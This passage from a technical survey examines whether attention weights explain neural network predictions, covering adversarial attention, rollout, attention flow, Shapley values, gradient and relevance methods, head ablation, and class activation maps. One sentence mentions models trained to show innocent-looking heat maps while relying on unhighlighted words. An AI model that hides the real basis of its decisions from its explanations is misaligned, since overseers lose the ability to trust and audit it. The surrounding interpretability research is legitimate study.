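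The adversaries still had F1 scores close to those of the original models, even with an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original weights. They scored 0.775 on diabetes, 0.942 on anemia, 0.823 on SST and 0.906 on IMDB. A larger λ on IMDB raised the divergence to 0.615, close to the maximum, and F1 was still 0.905. On the diabetes data, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the score with equal weights. So two classifiers can be about equally accurate on film reviews and give almost entirely different heat maps, but on the diabetes data the weights can change less before performance drops.

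Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasized that, for a comparable change in the attention weights, the trained adversaries' predictions changed more than those from Jain and Wallace's search. For the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search had put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words a weight above 0.1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also transplanted the adversary's weights into the word-level network (last row of the table). On SST and IMDB, these weights performed much worse than equal weights. Anemia was an exception, which they attribute to its many positive examples and to an adversary whose weights stayed closer to the original ones. They took the poor results elsewhere as evidence that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations.

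This conclusion is doubtful for explanations of the adversary itself. The adversary is trained to move attention away from the words that the original model weighted heavily, so the words it attends to are likely to be uninformative on their own. But it also trains its own encoder, which can move evidence to the positions that get the attention. Its weights might then correctly identify the vectors that its decision depends on. The word-level network would still fail with these weights because it receives only the words at those positions, not the vectors. The test shows that the original weights are better for finding informative words, but not which model has the more faithful heat maps.

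Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTM classifiers on some tasks. On most of their datasets, they found that the trade-off between changing the weights and preserving the predictions suggests that attention is easy to manipulate. They wrote that this should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model connects inputs to outputs cautious. But they denied that the earlier experiments had shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

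### Paired texts and translation

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, thought the dispute had relied too heavily on text classification. They altered the attention weights of recurrent models for a wider range of tasks, in three ways: training and testing with equal weights, using equal weights only in testing, and shuffling the learned weights in testing. The table gives some of their results for models with additive attention. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

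| Task | Original score | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights in testing | Shuffled weights in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

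Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the query comes from. A sentiment classifier uses the same learned query for every review, so each weight depends only on the review itself. They argue that attention in this case works as a gate, which lets more or less of each vector through, and that its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. In natural language inference, question answering and translation, the query comes from a second text or from the words produced so far, so the weights depend on that as well.

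Calling the component a "gate" is weaker evidence than they suggest. A gate that passes only the vector for "waste" would determine what reaches the output layer, and the formula for contributions holds whatever the component is called. The small losses in the first column of changes are better evidence, and they match Neely and colleagues' finding that such classifiers hardly need learned weights.

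The large losses in inference come from the model's design. In the model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the output layer receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects only the weights. Fixing the weights therefore removes the second sentence from the computation, and the model has to predict how the two sentences are related from the first alone. Its accuracy on SNLI falls from 75.7% to 33.9%, almost exactly what random guessing would achieve with three classes. The experiment shows that this model depends on its attention weights, but a model for the same task in which the second sentence could affect the output by another route might depend on them much less.

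Even when a model's prediction depends on its attention weights, other weights can give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace found very different weights with the same prediction in every dataset they tested, including SNLI. In one SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop, and the second says a man is running on foot. Moving the attention to other words in the first sentence changed the output by only 0.002. Random changes to the weights usually ruin the prediction in such a model, but a deliberate search can still find changes that preserve it, because in any task, longer texts give the weights more directions in which to change without affecting the prediction.

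Self-attention behaved differently from the single attention layer on sentiment tasks. Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for classification and inference, trained a transformer to translate, and then shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including the classification of single texts. In the translation model, shuffling the weights that connect the decoder to the source sentence caused some of the largest drops, because it almost stopped information from reaching the decoder. A transformer needs its attention weights because they determine what each position's vector contains. The weights are therefore important to the prediction, but a large weight on a word doesn't mean that the word is the reason for the prediction.

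### What an explanation has to do

Much of the dispute comes from different ideas of what an explanation is. Bibal and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's view that Jain and Wallace tested whether similar decisions come with similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter focused more on whether the alternative weights came from a comparable model. The evidence supports using attention weights as explanations under some definitions and counts against it under others.

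If an explanation only has to describe how the network computed one score, it can be accurate even when other attention weights would have given the same score. A grocery receipt is similarly accurate even though other items could have added up to the same total. The contribution formula is exact where it holds, but the attention weights are only one of its two factors.

Naim and Asher use a more demanding definition, under which an explanation is faithful only if the prediction would have been different without the thing that explains it. The weights of many sentiment classifiers fail this test, because shuffling or replacing them often leaves the prediction unchanged. Weights do better in models that diagnose diabetes or compare two sentences, at least when the changes are random. *Why Attention is not Explanation* (Grimsley and colleagues, 2020) rejects causal explanations from attention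 weights altogether. Its reason, as Bibal and colleagues summarize it, is that researchers cannot isolate the attention layer's effect on the output from that of the other components. This seems too strong, since the experiments above measure what happens when only the weights change. But their results depend on the encoder and the output layer, so they can't be transferred to a network with a different design. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) similarly concludes that attention is not guaranteed to explain predictions on every task.

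Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to identify the words responsible for a decision. If this means that a very different heat map should not be able to produce the same decision, attention fails on most of their datasets, and the trained adversaries confirm this for whole models. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the requirement makes sense under a strict definition of transparency. The word-level network supports a weaker claim, that words with large weights tend to be informative about the label. This may be enough for someone who wants to find the relevant passages in a long document without knowing exactly how the model used them.

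Finally, an explanation may only have to be plausible. Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators the three words with the largest weights in each of 200 texts, half with their original weights and half with shuffled ones, and asked whether the words were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews, the annotators found the words relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights, but shuffling lowered the model's accuracy only from 91% to 84%. On a simple question-answering task, it lowered accuracy from 98% to 24%. People can tell sensible weights from shuffled ones in both tasks, but for the film reviews their judgment is weak evidence of whether the model needed those weights. Researchers have even trained models to produce innocent-looking heat maps while relying on words that are not highlighted in them.

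## Combining weights across the heads and layers of a transformer

The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a single prediction for a text of 100 tokens involves 1.44 million attention weights. A classifier built on BERT usually predicts from the final vector of the classification token. Only 1,200 weights in the last layer (12 heads × 100 tokens) lead directly to that vector, and they apply to vectors that the eleven earlier layers have already mixed.

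Skip connections and feed-forward blocks also affect what reaches the top layer, and attention weights don't measure their effects. Because a feed-forward block is non-linear, it can strengthen, weaken or reverse the evidence that attention has brought in, but methods that use only attention weights ignore these blocks. To get one number per token, researchers also have to decide how to merge the heads, how to link the layers and how much to allow for the skip connections.

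### How much of its own token a position keeps

The easiest option is to show only the last layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. This assumes that the vector at each position still represents the token that was input there. Brunner and colleagues tested this assumption on BERT with 408 examples averaging 58 tokens.

They trained a linear map from a layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, then looked up the nearest token in the same text. Even from the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. They also measured each input token's share of the influence on a given vector, calculated as the size of the vector's gradient with respect to that token divided by the total for all tokens. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. It always had the largest share in the first three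 layers, but in the last two, another token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

The two results are compatible, because a vector needs to keep only a little of a word to show which of 58 tokens it came from. The second matters more for heat maps, because a large last-layer weight on "waste" applies to a vector in which, by this measure, "waste" typically has about a tenth of the influence. That is still six times an equal share, and Brunner and colleagues found that the nearest words contributed more than the other surrounding words, so the heat map may at least point to the right part of the text.

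### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Attention rollout, the simpler one, treats each weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the share that travels by that path, and adding up all the paths between two positions gives the total. In matrix form, with the weights of layer l averaged over its heads in a matrix Aₗ, this is

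Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

rollout = Âₗ Âₗ₋₁ … Â₁, with l as the top layer

Each row of Aₗ contains the weights that one position gives to the positions in the layer below. The identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the skip connection, which passes each position's vector straight to the same position in the layer above.

Suppose a network with two layers processes a text of two tokens, and the classifier reads the first position. The rows of the first layer's attention matrix are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), and those of the second are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). A heat map of the second layer would show 0.4 for token 1 and 0.6 for token 2.

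Averaging with the identity turns the first layer's rows into (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), and the second layer's into (0.7, 0.3) and (0.25, 0.75). The first position's rollout is then

token 1: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

token 2: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

Token 1 is now slightly ahead, reversing the order in the top layer. But the reversal depends on the allowance for skip connections. Without it, multiplying the original matrices gives 0.44 for token 1 and 0.56 for token 2. If the skip connection gets a share s instead of one half, token 1 gets 0.44 − 0.28s + 0.84s², which exceeds 0.5 only when s is above about 0.48. The attention weights don't determine s. In a real network, it depends on how long the skipped vector is compared with the vector that the heads add, which varies by layer and position.

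Rollout also produces the same map for every class, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". This is because the formula contains only attention weights, which the network computes before the output layer compares the classes. The last-layer map has the same limitation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that rollout cannot distinguish support from opposition, so contributions that cancel out in the network add up on the map. They found that rollout often highlighted irrelevant tokens.

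Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads, that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The model was right 96% of the time, but its attention weights were almost uniform in the upper layers. To measure each token's importance in 2,000 texts, Abnar and Zuidema replaced the tokens one at a time with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared these measurements with the classification token's attention using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

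| Correlation with the effect of replacing a token | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of that layer | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout over all six layers did far better than the last layer alone, but hardly any better than the first layer's raw weights, which need no combining. It also barely beat the first layer when the standard was input gradients (0.54 versus 0.53).

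The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 is odd because rollout there differs from raw attention only by the identity matrix, which raises the classification token's weight on itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The rank of that one token seems to have had a large effect on the correlation, which is a reason not to rely on small differences in this table.

On a more typical classifier, the advantage of rollout and attention flow over raw attention almost disappears. For DistilBERT trained on film review sentences, last-layer scores correlated with gradients at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. These numbers come from only 100 texts, but they fit the later finding by Neely and colleagues that rollout on DistilBERT barely agreed with other explanation methods.

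In text generators, rollout is also biased toward the start of the text, as Abnar and Zuidema pointed out. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so every multiplication moves weight toward the first token. Suppose a text has three tokens and each position divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. The third position's rollout is 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67 after one layer, and 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 after 12 layers, although no head gave the first token more attention than the others. Attention sinks, in which heads do give the first token extra attention, make the bias worse.

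### Attention flow and Shapley values

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe split its capacity. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the position the classifier reads.

In the example with two tokens, the top position connects to the two middle positions with capacities of 0.7 and 0.3. Token 1 connects to them with capacities of 0.6 and 0.3, so its maximum flow is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Token 2 connects to them with capacities of 0.4 and 0.7, so its maximum flow is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. These scores add up to 1.6, even though the top position can receive only 1 in total, because the method computes each token's flow separately, with the full capacity of every connection available.

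Flow therefore gives tokens higher scores than rollout does and tends to spread importance over several of them. Abnar and Zuidema consider flow more reliable because, they argue, rollout relies too much on exact proportions for such a rough model of the network. But flow is much slower. In the worst case, doubling the length of a text multiplies rollout's computing time by 4 and flow's by 16. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for this reason.

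In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) gave a theoretical argument for attention flow. In a cooperative game, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. Only Shapley values divide the payoff in a way that meets certain standards of fairness. For example, two players who always add the same amount must receive the same share, and a player who never adds anything must receive nothing.

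According to a proof in "Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations", attention weights cannot be Shapley values unless all players receive equal attention. Shapley values must add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. But each token gives out exactly 1 unit of attention, so each adds the same amount to the total however much it receives, and their Shapley values would have to be equal. The paper extends this argument to rollout. It rules out leave-one-out for a different reason, which is that leave-one-out only measures what a token adds when all the others are present. The paper claims that attention flow does qualify if the players all come from one layer and the payoff is the total flow, because tokens in the same layer have no connections to each other, so blocking one doesn't affect the flow through the rest.

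Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, found that this step is mistaken because tokens in one layer can still compete for capacity further along. In the two-token example, token 1 alone can carry 0.9, token 2 alone can carry 0.7, and together they carry 1. Token 1 therefore adds 0.9 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, which average to a Shapley value of 0.6. Token 2 adds 0.7 or 0.1, so its value is 0.4. These values differ from the separate flows of 0.9 and 0.7.

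Computing a single maximum flow for the whole network, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe, doesn't solve the problem. Token 1 could carry anything from 0.3 to 0.9 of the total, with token 2 carrying the rest, and each such division is a maximum flow. The explanation would depend on which one the algorithm found. This is awkward, since they recommend the method partly because Shapley values are unique.

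Metzger and colleagues made the claim hold by computing each token's flow separately and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values by definition, a result they call trivial. In the example, the payoff for the two tokens together would be 1.6, more than the network can carry. They also extended attention flow to text generators and translation models, with a correction that gives every token the same score when all the weights are equal.

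Even a valid proof would explain little about the classifier's decision, because the payoff is an amount of flow. If the classifier reads a single position, the maximum total flow is always 1, because that position's weights sum to 1 and so do the weights of every position below it. The total flow therefore can't reflect such a model's confidence, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that it does. They acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether the prediction is correct.

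### Gradients and relevance propagation

The output layer has to enter the calculation if the map is to depend on the class. The simplest way is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight before combining the layers. Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with relevance propagation, which starts with a relevance of 1 on the chosen class and passes it down through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

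Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) Rᵢ

Here xⱼ is an input to the layer, wⱼᵢ is the weight connecting it to output i, and Rᵢ is the relevance of output i. If an output with a relevance of 1 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

This rule causes problems at two places in a transformer. The first is where a skip connection joins the main path, because the two vectors added there may have large entries with opposite signs. If an entry is 100 in the skip connection and −99 in the output of the attention heads, the sum is 1, and dividing its relevance in proportion assigns 100 times that relevance to the skip connection and −99 times to the heads. The second is inside the attention layer, where the network multiplies weights by value vectors. The relevance of the same product can be assigned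 to both factors, so the total is no longer preserved. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance at these points so that each branch receives a share between zero and the total.

They then build a map for each layer from the relevance R of its attention weights and the gradient G of the class score with respect to those weights:

Āₗ = I + average over heads of (G ⊙ R)⁺

Here ⊙ is again entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means that negative numbers become zero. Multiplying these matrices across layers, as in rollout, and taking the classification token's row gives one score per token.

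A head that has no effect on the class now drops out, whereas rollout counts all heads equally. The skip connection's share is no longer fixed at half, because the attention term grows and shrinks with its effect on the class. But if that term is small compared with 1, the product is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' maps, and paths through several layers contribute little. Because negative numbers are removed, the map for a class can't show evidence against it, so a user would have to draw the map for a competing class to find that evidence.

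Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over earlier methods on images and text. Part of their evidence comes from comparing the maps with object outlines and with passages that people had marked as reasons, which tests plausibility. They also removed pixels in order of relevance, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. Gradient-weighted attention from all layers also did better in Liu and colleagues' violation test than gradient-weighted attention from the last layer alone.

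Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended relevance propagation by deriving separate rules for the softmax and for the multiplications inside the attention layer. Their method passes relevance through the whole network to the input tokens, including through the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't need to multiply attention maps at the end. Because relevance also passes through the softmax to the queries and keys, the result includes a token's influence on where the heads attend. They report more faithful explanations than earlier methods for several large language models and vision transformers, using about as much computation as one backward pass (the pass that produces gradients). Attention weights are only one of many quantities in this calculation. The method needs full access to the network and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

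### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compared attention-based scores with SHAP on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news topics. They set negative gradients to zero, multiplied each attention weight by its gradient and averaged the results over all layers and heads. They then used these averages to define the payoff in a Shapley calculation.

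The Shapley calculation makes no difference in their most successful version, because the payoff for a group of tokens is the sum of those tokens' scores in the classification token's row. Each token's Shapley value is therefore proportional to its original score. The method amounts to attention times gradient, averaged over layers without multiplying the layers together. The table shows its comprehensiveness, which is the drop in predicted probability after masking the highest-ranked tokens (higher is better).

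| Comprehensiveness | SST-2 (review sentences) | IMDb (full reviews) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention from the classification token × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention weights alone were clearly better than random scores, and weighting them by gradients improved them a great deal. On review sentences, the gradient-weighted version did about as well as SHAP. On full reviews, it did better than SHAP in this test but worse in the sufficiency test, which keeps only the highest-ranked tokens. It needs one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP runs the model on many masked copies of the text.

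Grad-SAM, an older method, adds up attention times gradient over all positions instead of only the classification token's row. It scored 0.152 on review sentences and 0.115 on full reviews. So which rows of the attention matrix a method uses can matter as much as whether it uses gradients.

Results from medical imaging are less favorable to rollout. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their deletion test, a form of erasure test, removes image patches from the most to the least important and measures the model's average confidence over the removals. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a higher score is better.

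| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Rollout with gradients, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Tracing the weights through the network with plain rollout worked no better than using the last layer alone. Adding gradients helped, but Grad-CAM did just as well without using attention weights. It combines the patches' vectors with the gradients of the class score.

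Most of the benefit of gradients seems to come from computing them for a specific class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, the advantage over plain attention disappeared. But in averaging, they also replaced negative gradients with their absolute values, which may explain part of the drop.

The method of removing patches also affected the results. With patches painted black, random deletion scored 0.355 and the best method 0.346, which makes all the methods look nearly useless. The differences in the table came from blocking attention to the removed patches instead, so that the network never received an unnatural black square as input. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, and a stronger model might produce a different ranking.

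Attention did best of eight explanation methods in a study of translation. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation via Attention-Guided Knowledge Distillation*, reasoned that a good explanation of one model should help another to imitate it. They used each method to map source words to translated words in an existing translation model, then trained a new model that received both the source sentence and the map. The attention map was an average over all heads and layers, without rollout or gradients.

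With maps from Marian-MT, a fairly small translation model, averaged attention was among the three most helpful methods for German, French and Arabic. The best gains over a model trained without maps were 20.0 BLEU points for German, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic. Most gradient methods helped less. With maps from mBART, a larger multilingual model, attention was less successful, and it made German translations worse with three of the four ways of feeding in the map. Value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other vectors change, was the best method for mBART in all three languages.

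These gains are far too large to be ordinary improvements in translation. In the main experiments, Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the correct translation, so a map could reveal that translation's length and which source word each of its words corresponds to. They call this an idealized setting and use the scores only to rank the methods. But the ranking has its own bias. They also trained a transformer to reproduce the maps, found attention maps the easiest to reproduce, and found that a method's maps helped translation more when the transformer could reproduce them accurately. Maps may therefore score well because they suit another transformer, whether or not they describe how the first one reached its output. The test is good evidence that averaged attention contains useful word alignments, which attention heat maps were first used to show.

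### Switching off heads and learning how much each one counts

Averaging treats every head as equally important, and researchers can test this assumption by switching heads off one at a time. The most direct of the methods Kadem and Zheng describe, which Michel and colleagues used in 2019, sets a head's output to zero and measures the loss of accuracy. For BERT this takes 144 evaluations, and most heads contributed little. Setting an output to zero may give later layers a vector unlike any they received in training, so some researchers replace it with the head's average output. Voita and colleagues, also in 2019, trained an on-off switch for each head with a penalty for leaving heads on, and found a small set of heads that was sufficient.

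Most heads in an averaged heat map may be adding noise. But testing heads one by one underestimates the importance of any head when another can do the same job. Testing every pair of BERT's heads would take 10,296 evaluations, and there are soon too many larger groups to test them all.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses measured effects to decide how much each head should count. The method is for language models that answer from a supplied text, where a user wants to know which passages led to the answer. It gives passage s the score

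score(s) = θ₁a₁(s) + … + θₘaₘ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the passage while the model writes its answer, and θₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove parts of the text in many training examples, record how much less likely the model's answer becomes, and fit the coefficients so that the scores predict these effects. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 coefficients.

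Nearly all the computation goes into finding the coefficients, before anyone asks for an explanation. Scoring a new answer then requires only the attention weights that the model already produces, while ordinary ablation requires running the model many times for each answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that their scores were about as accurate as those from methods that use many ablations. They also used the scores to discard unimportant passages, which improved the model's answers.

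This is probably the best case for using attention weights to explain large transformers. A heat map treats the weights as evidence of what matters, whereas this method uses them as inputs to a predictor and gets its evidence from ablation. Each head has the same coefficient for every text, so the scores could be wrong where a head behaves unusually. The coefficients have to be fitted again for each model. The method also requires access to the attention weights, which companies that offer a model only through an interface generally don't provide.

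### Why a head attended where it did

All these methods take the attention weights as given, but a user might reasonably ask why a head gave a particular token a large weight. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) addresses this question for language models. It relies on an approximate breakdown of each position's vector into features, which are directions that often correspond to recognizable concepts. If the vector at the query's position is approximately a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … and the one at the key's position is b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + …, then the attention score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

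score ≈ Σₘ Σₙ aₘbₙ (fₘᵀ W gₙ)

where the matrix W combines the head's learned matrices for queries and keys, including the division by √d. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, a head might attend to "Sally" because a feature for "the current word is Aunt" matches a feature for "the previous word was Aunt". An ordinary heat map would show the link between the two words but not the reason for it.

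The breakdown leaves out anything the features don't capture, and it explains a token's score before the softmax, not its final weight. It also requires a separate set of features learned for the model being studied, which takes far more work than drawing a heat map. But it helps explain how the scores are computed, which value norms and contribution formulas don't.

A readable pattern in one head can still be misleading about the network. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the Wen and colleagues who measured mutual information) studied transformers that process strings of brackets and must track which brackets are open, up to a fixed depth of nesting. In the obvious solution, each position attends to the most recent bracket that is still open, so one might expect this pattern in any network that succeeds.

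Wen, Li and colleagues proved that it need not appear. They derived a condition that networks solving the task must satisfy, and showed that a very wide range of solutions meets it. The attention pattern in a single layer can be almost random and the network can still work correctly, because the rest of the network compensates. In their experiments, networks that learned the task through ordinary training also had very different attention patterns, even when the researchers heavily restricted the architecture.

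The theorem rules out the common argument that a network must be using a certain method because one of its heads shows the pattern the method would produce, or must not be using it because no head does. The theorem concerns an artificial language and small networks, so it doesn't show that attention patterns in BERT are arbitrary.

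## Attention maps in image classifiers

Some convolutional image classifiers can produce an exact map of their own decisions without an attention layer. Whether a network can do this depends on its last two layers. For networks that can't, researchers have rebuilt the final layers, trained an extra module to draw the map, or used methods that don't require changing the network.

### Class activation mapping

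A convolutional network turns an image into a coarse grid with a vector at each position. Each entry of the vector belongs to a channel, which responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) used networks in which only two steps follow the last grid. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over all positions, and one linear layer computes the class scores from those averages. If Aₖ(p) is the value of channel k at position p, Z is the number of positions, and wₖ is the weight that links channel k to a class, then, leaving out any constant term,

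class score = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

Both steps are linear, so the order of the sums doesn't matter:

class score = (1/Z) Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)

A class activation map is the weighted sum of the channels at each position in a grid, using the weights for one class. Suppose a grid has four positions and two channels. One channel responds to ears, with values of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the other responds to grass, with values of 0, 0, 2 and 2. If the weights for "cat" are 1 for ears and −0.5 for grass, the map is 4, 0, −1 and −1. The average of these values is the class score, 0.5.

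This network is an attention-pooling classifier whose attention weights are all fixed at 1/Z. A class activation map shows each input's own class score, the factor that an attention heat map leaves out. It omits the attention weights, but this loses no information because they are all equal. Each class has its own map, which can contain negative values.

The map is exact for positions in the last grid, but not for pixels. The vector at each position depends on a large area of the image, so context mixing affects these maps too. The grid is also coarse. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid.

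Other popular networks didn't end this way. VGG-16, for example, joins all the vectors in its last grid into one long vector and passes it through three linear layers with ReLUs between them. Each position has its own weights, so a channel has no single wₖ, and the ReLUs prevent an exact split into contributions. Zhou and colleagues replaced such layers with average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only one or two percentage points in most cases, but the map explains the altered network, which may make different decisions from the original.

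### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017) made it possible to draw a similar map without changing the network. It replaces the weight wₖ with the average gradient of the class score S with respect to channel k:

aₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

map(p) = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ(p))

If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, each of these derivatives equals wₖ/Z, so aₖ is also wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. In the cat example, the evidence from the grass would disappear from the map.

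For other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation. The gradients describe only the effects of small changes, and averaging them assumes that a channel has the same effect everywhere. Suppose a channel has a value of 3 at the top of the image, where its gradient is 1, and a value of 0 at the bottom, where its gradient is −1. The average gradient is 0, so the channel contributes nothing to the map, although multiplying value by gradient at each position would give a contribution of 3.

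### Attention inside the classifier

An attention branch network, which Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the map part of the computation. After the first part of a convolutional network, the design splits in two. One branch computes class activation maps, combines them into a single map with values between 0 and 1, and makes a prediction of its own. The other branch receives the grid after the map has changed it,

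new grid = (1 + map) ⊙ old grid

and makes the final prediction. Training minimizes the classification errors of both branches together.

The map affects the decision, but it doesn't control what reaches the output. A position keeps its full value where the map is 0 and has it doubled where the map is 1, so dark areas can still supply most of the evidence. Later non-linear layers can also reverse the effect of anything the map has strengthened. The map's values aren't attention weights in the sense used so far, because they don't have to sum to 1.

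Pathology networks that pool patches by attention come closer to the conditions for a readable map, because their encoders usually process each patch separately. The design in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* scores each patch vector hₜ with the small neural network of additive attention, and a variant adds a gate:

score = wᵀ(tanh(Vhₜ) ⊙ sigmoid(Uhₜ))

w and the matrices V and U are learned during training, and the sigmoid turns each entry of its input into a number between 0 and 1. The gate makes the score more flexible, since tanh is nearly linear for small inputs.

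Additive MIL, the design by Javed and colleagues (2022) described earlier, moves the classifier ψ inside the sum:

standard: class score = ψ(α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ)

additive: class score = ψ(α₁h₁) + … + ψ(αₙhₙ)

Each term in the additive version is one patch's exact contribution, but the two designs can produce different outputs. In the earlier hidden-unit example, two patches produced 0.5 together but 0 separately, so the additive version would produce 0. ψ can no longer add up weak evidence from several patches before applying a threshold, so the network has to learn to detect that evidence another way.

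Like RETAIN's formula, the exact sum treats the attention weights as fixed, so doctors need to run the network again to see what it would predict without a particular area of tissue.

### T-TAME, a module for existing networks

Designs like these don't help someone who already has a trained classifier and wants to keep it. In *T-TAME*, Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2024) left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate attention module to produce the maps. They did this for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, all trained on ImageNet.

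The T-TAME module takes its input from the last three pooling layers in VGG-16, the last three stages in ResNet-50, and the last three transformer layers in ViT-B-16. The transformer layers don't output a grid, so T-TAME drops the classification token and arranges the 196 patch vectors in a 14×14 grid. A separate branch processes each of the three grids and enlarges the smaller ones to match the largest. A final layer combines the branches' outputs into 1,000 maps, one per ImageNet class, with values between 0 and 1 during training.

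Training runs the classifier twice on each image. The first run gives the predicted class and the grids from which the module draws its maps. The map for the predicted class then serves as a mask that darkens parts of the image, and the classifier processes the masked image. The module learns by minimizing

loss = 1.5 × CE + 2 × (mean of E^0.3 + 0.005 × V)

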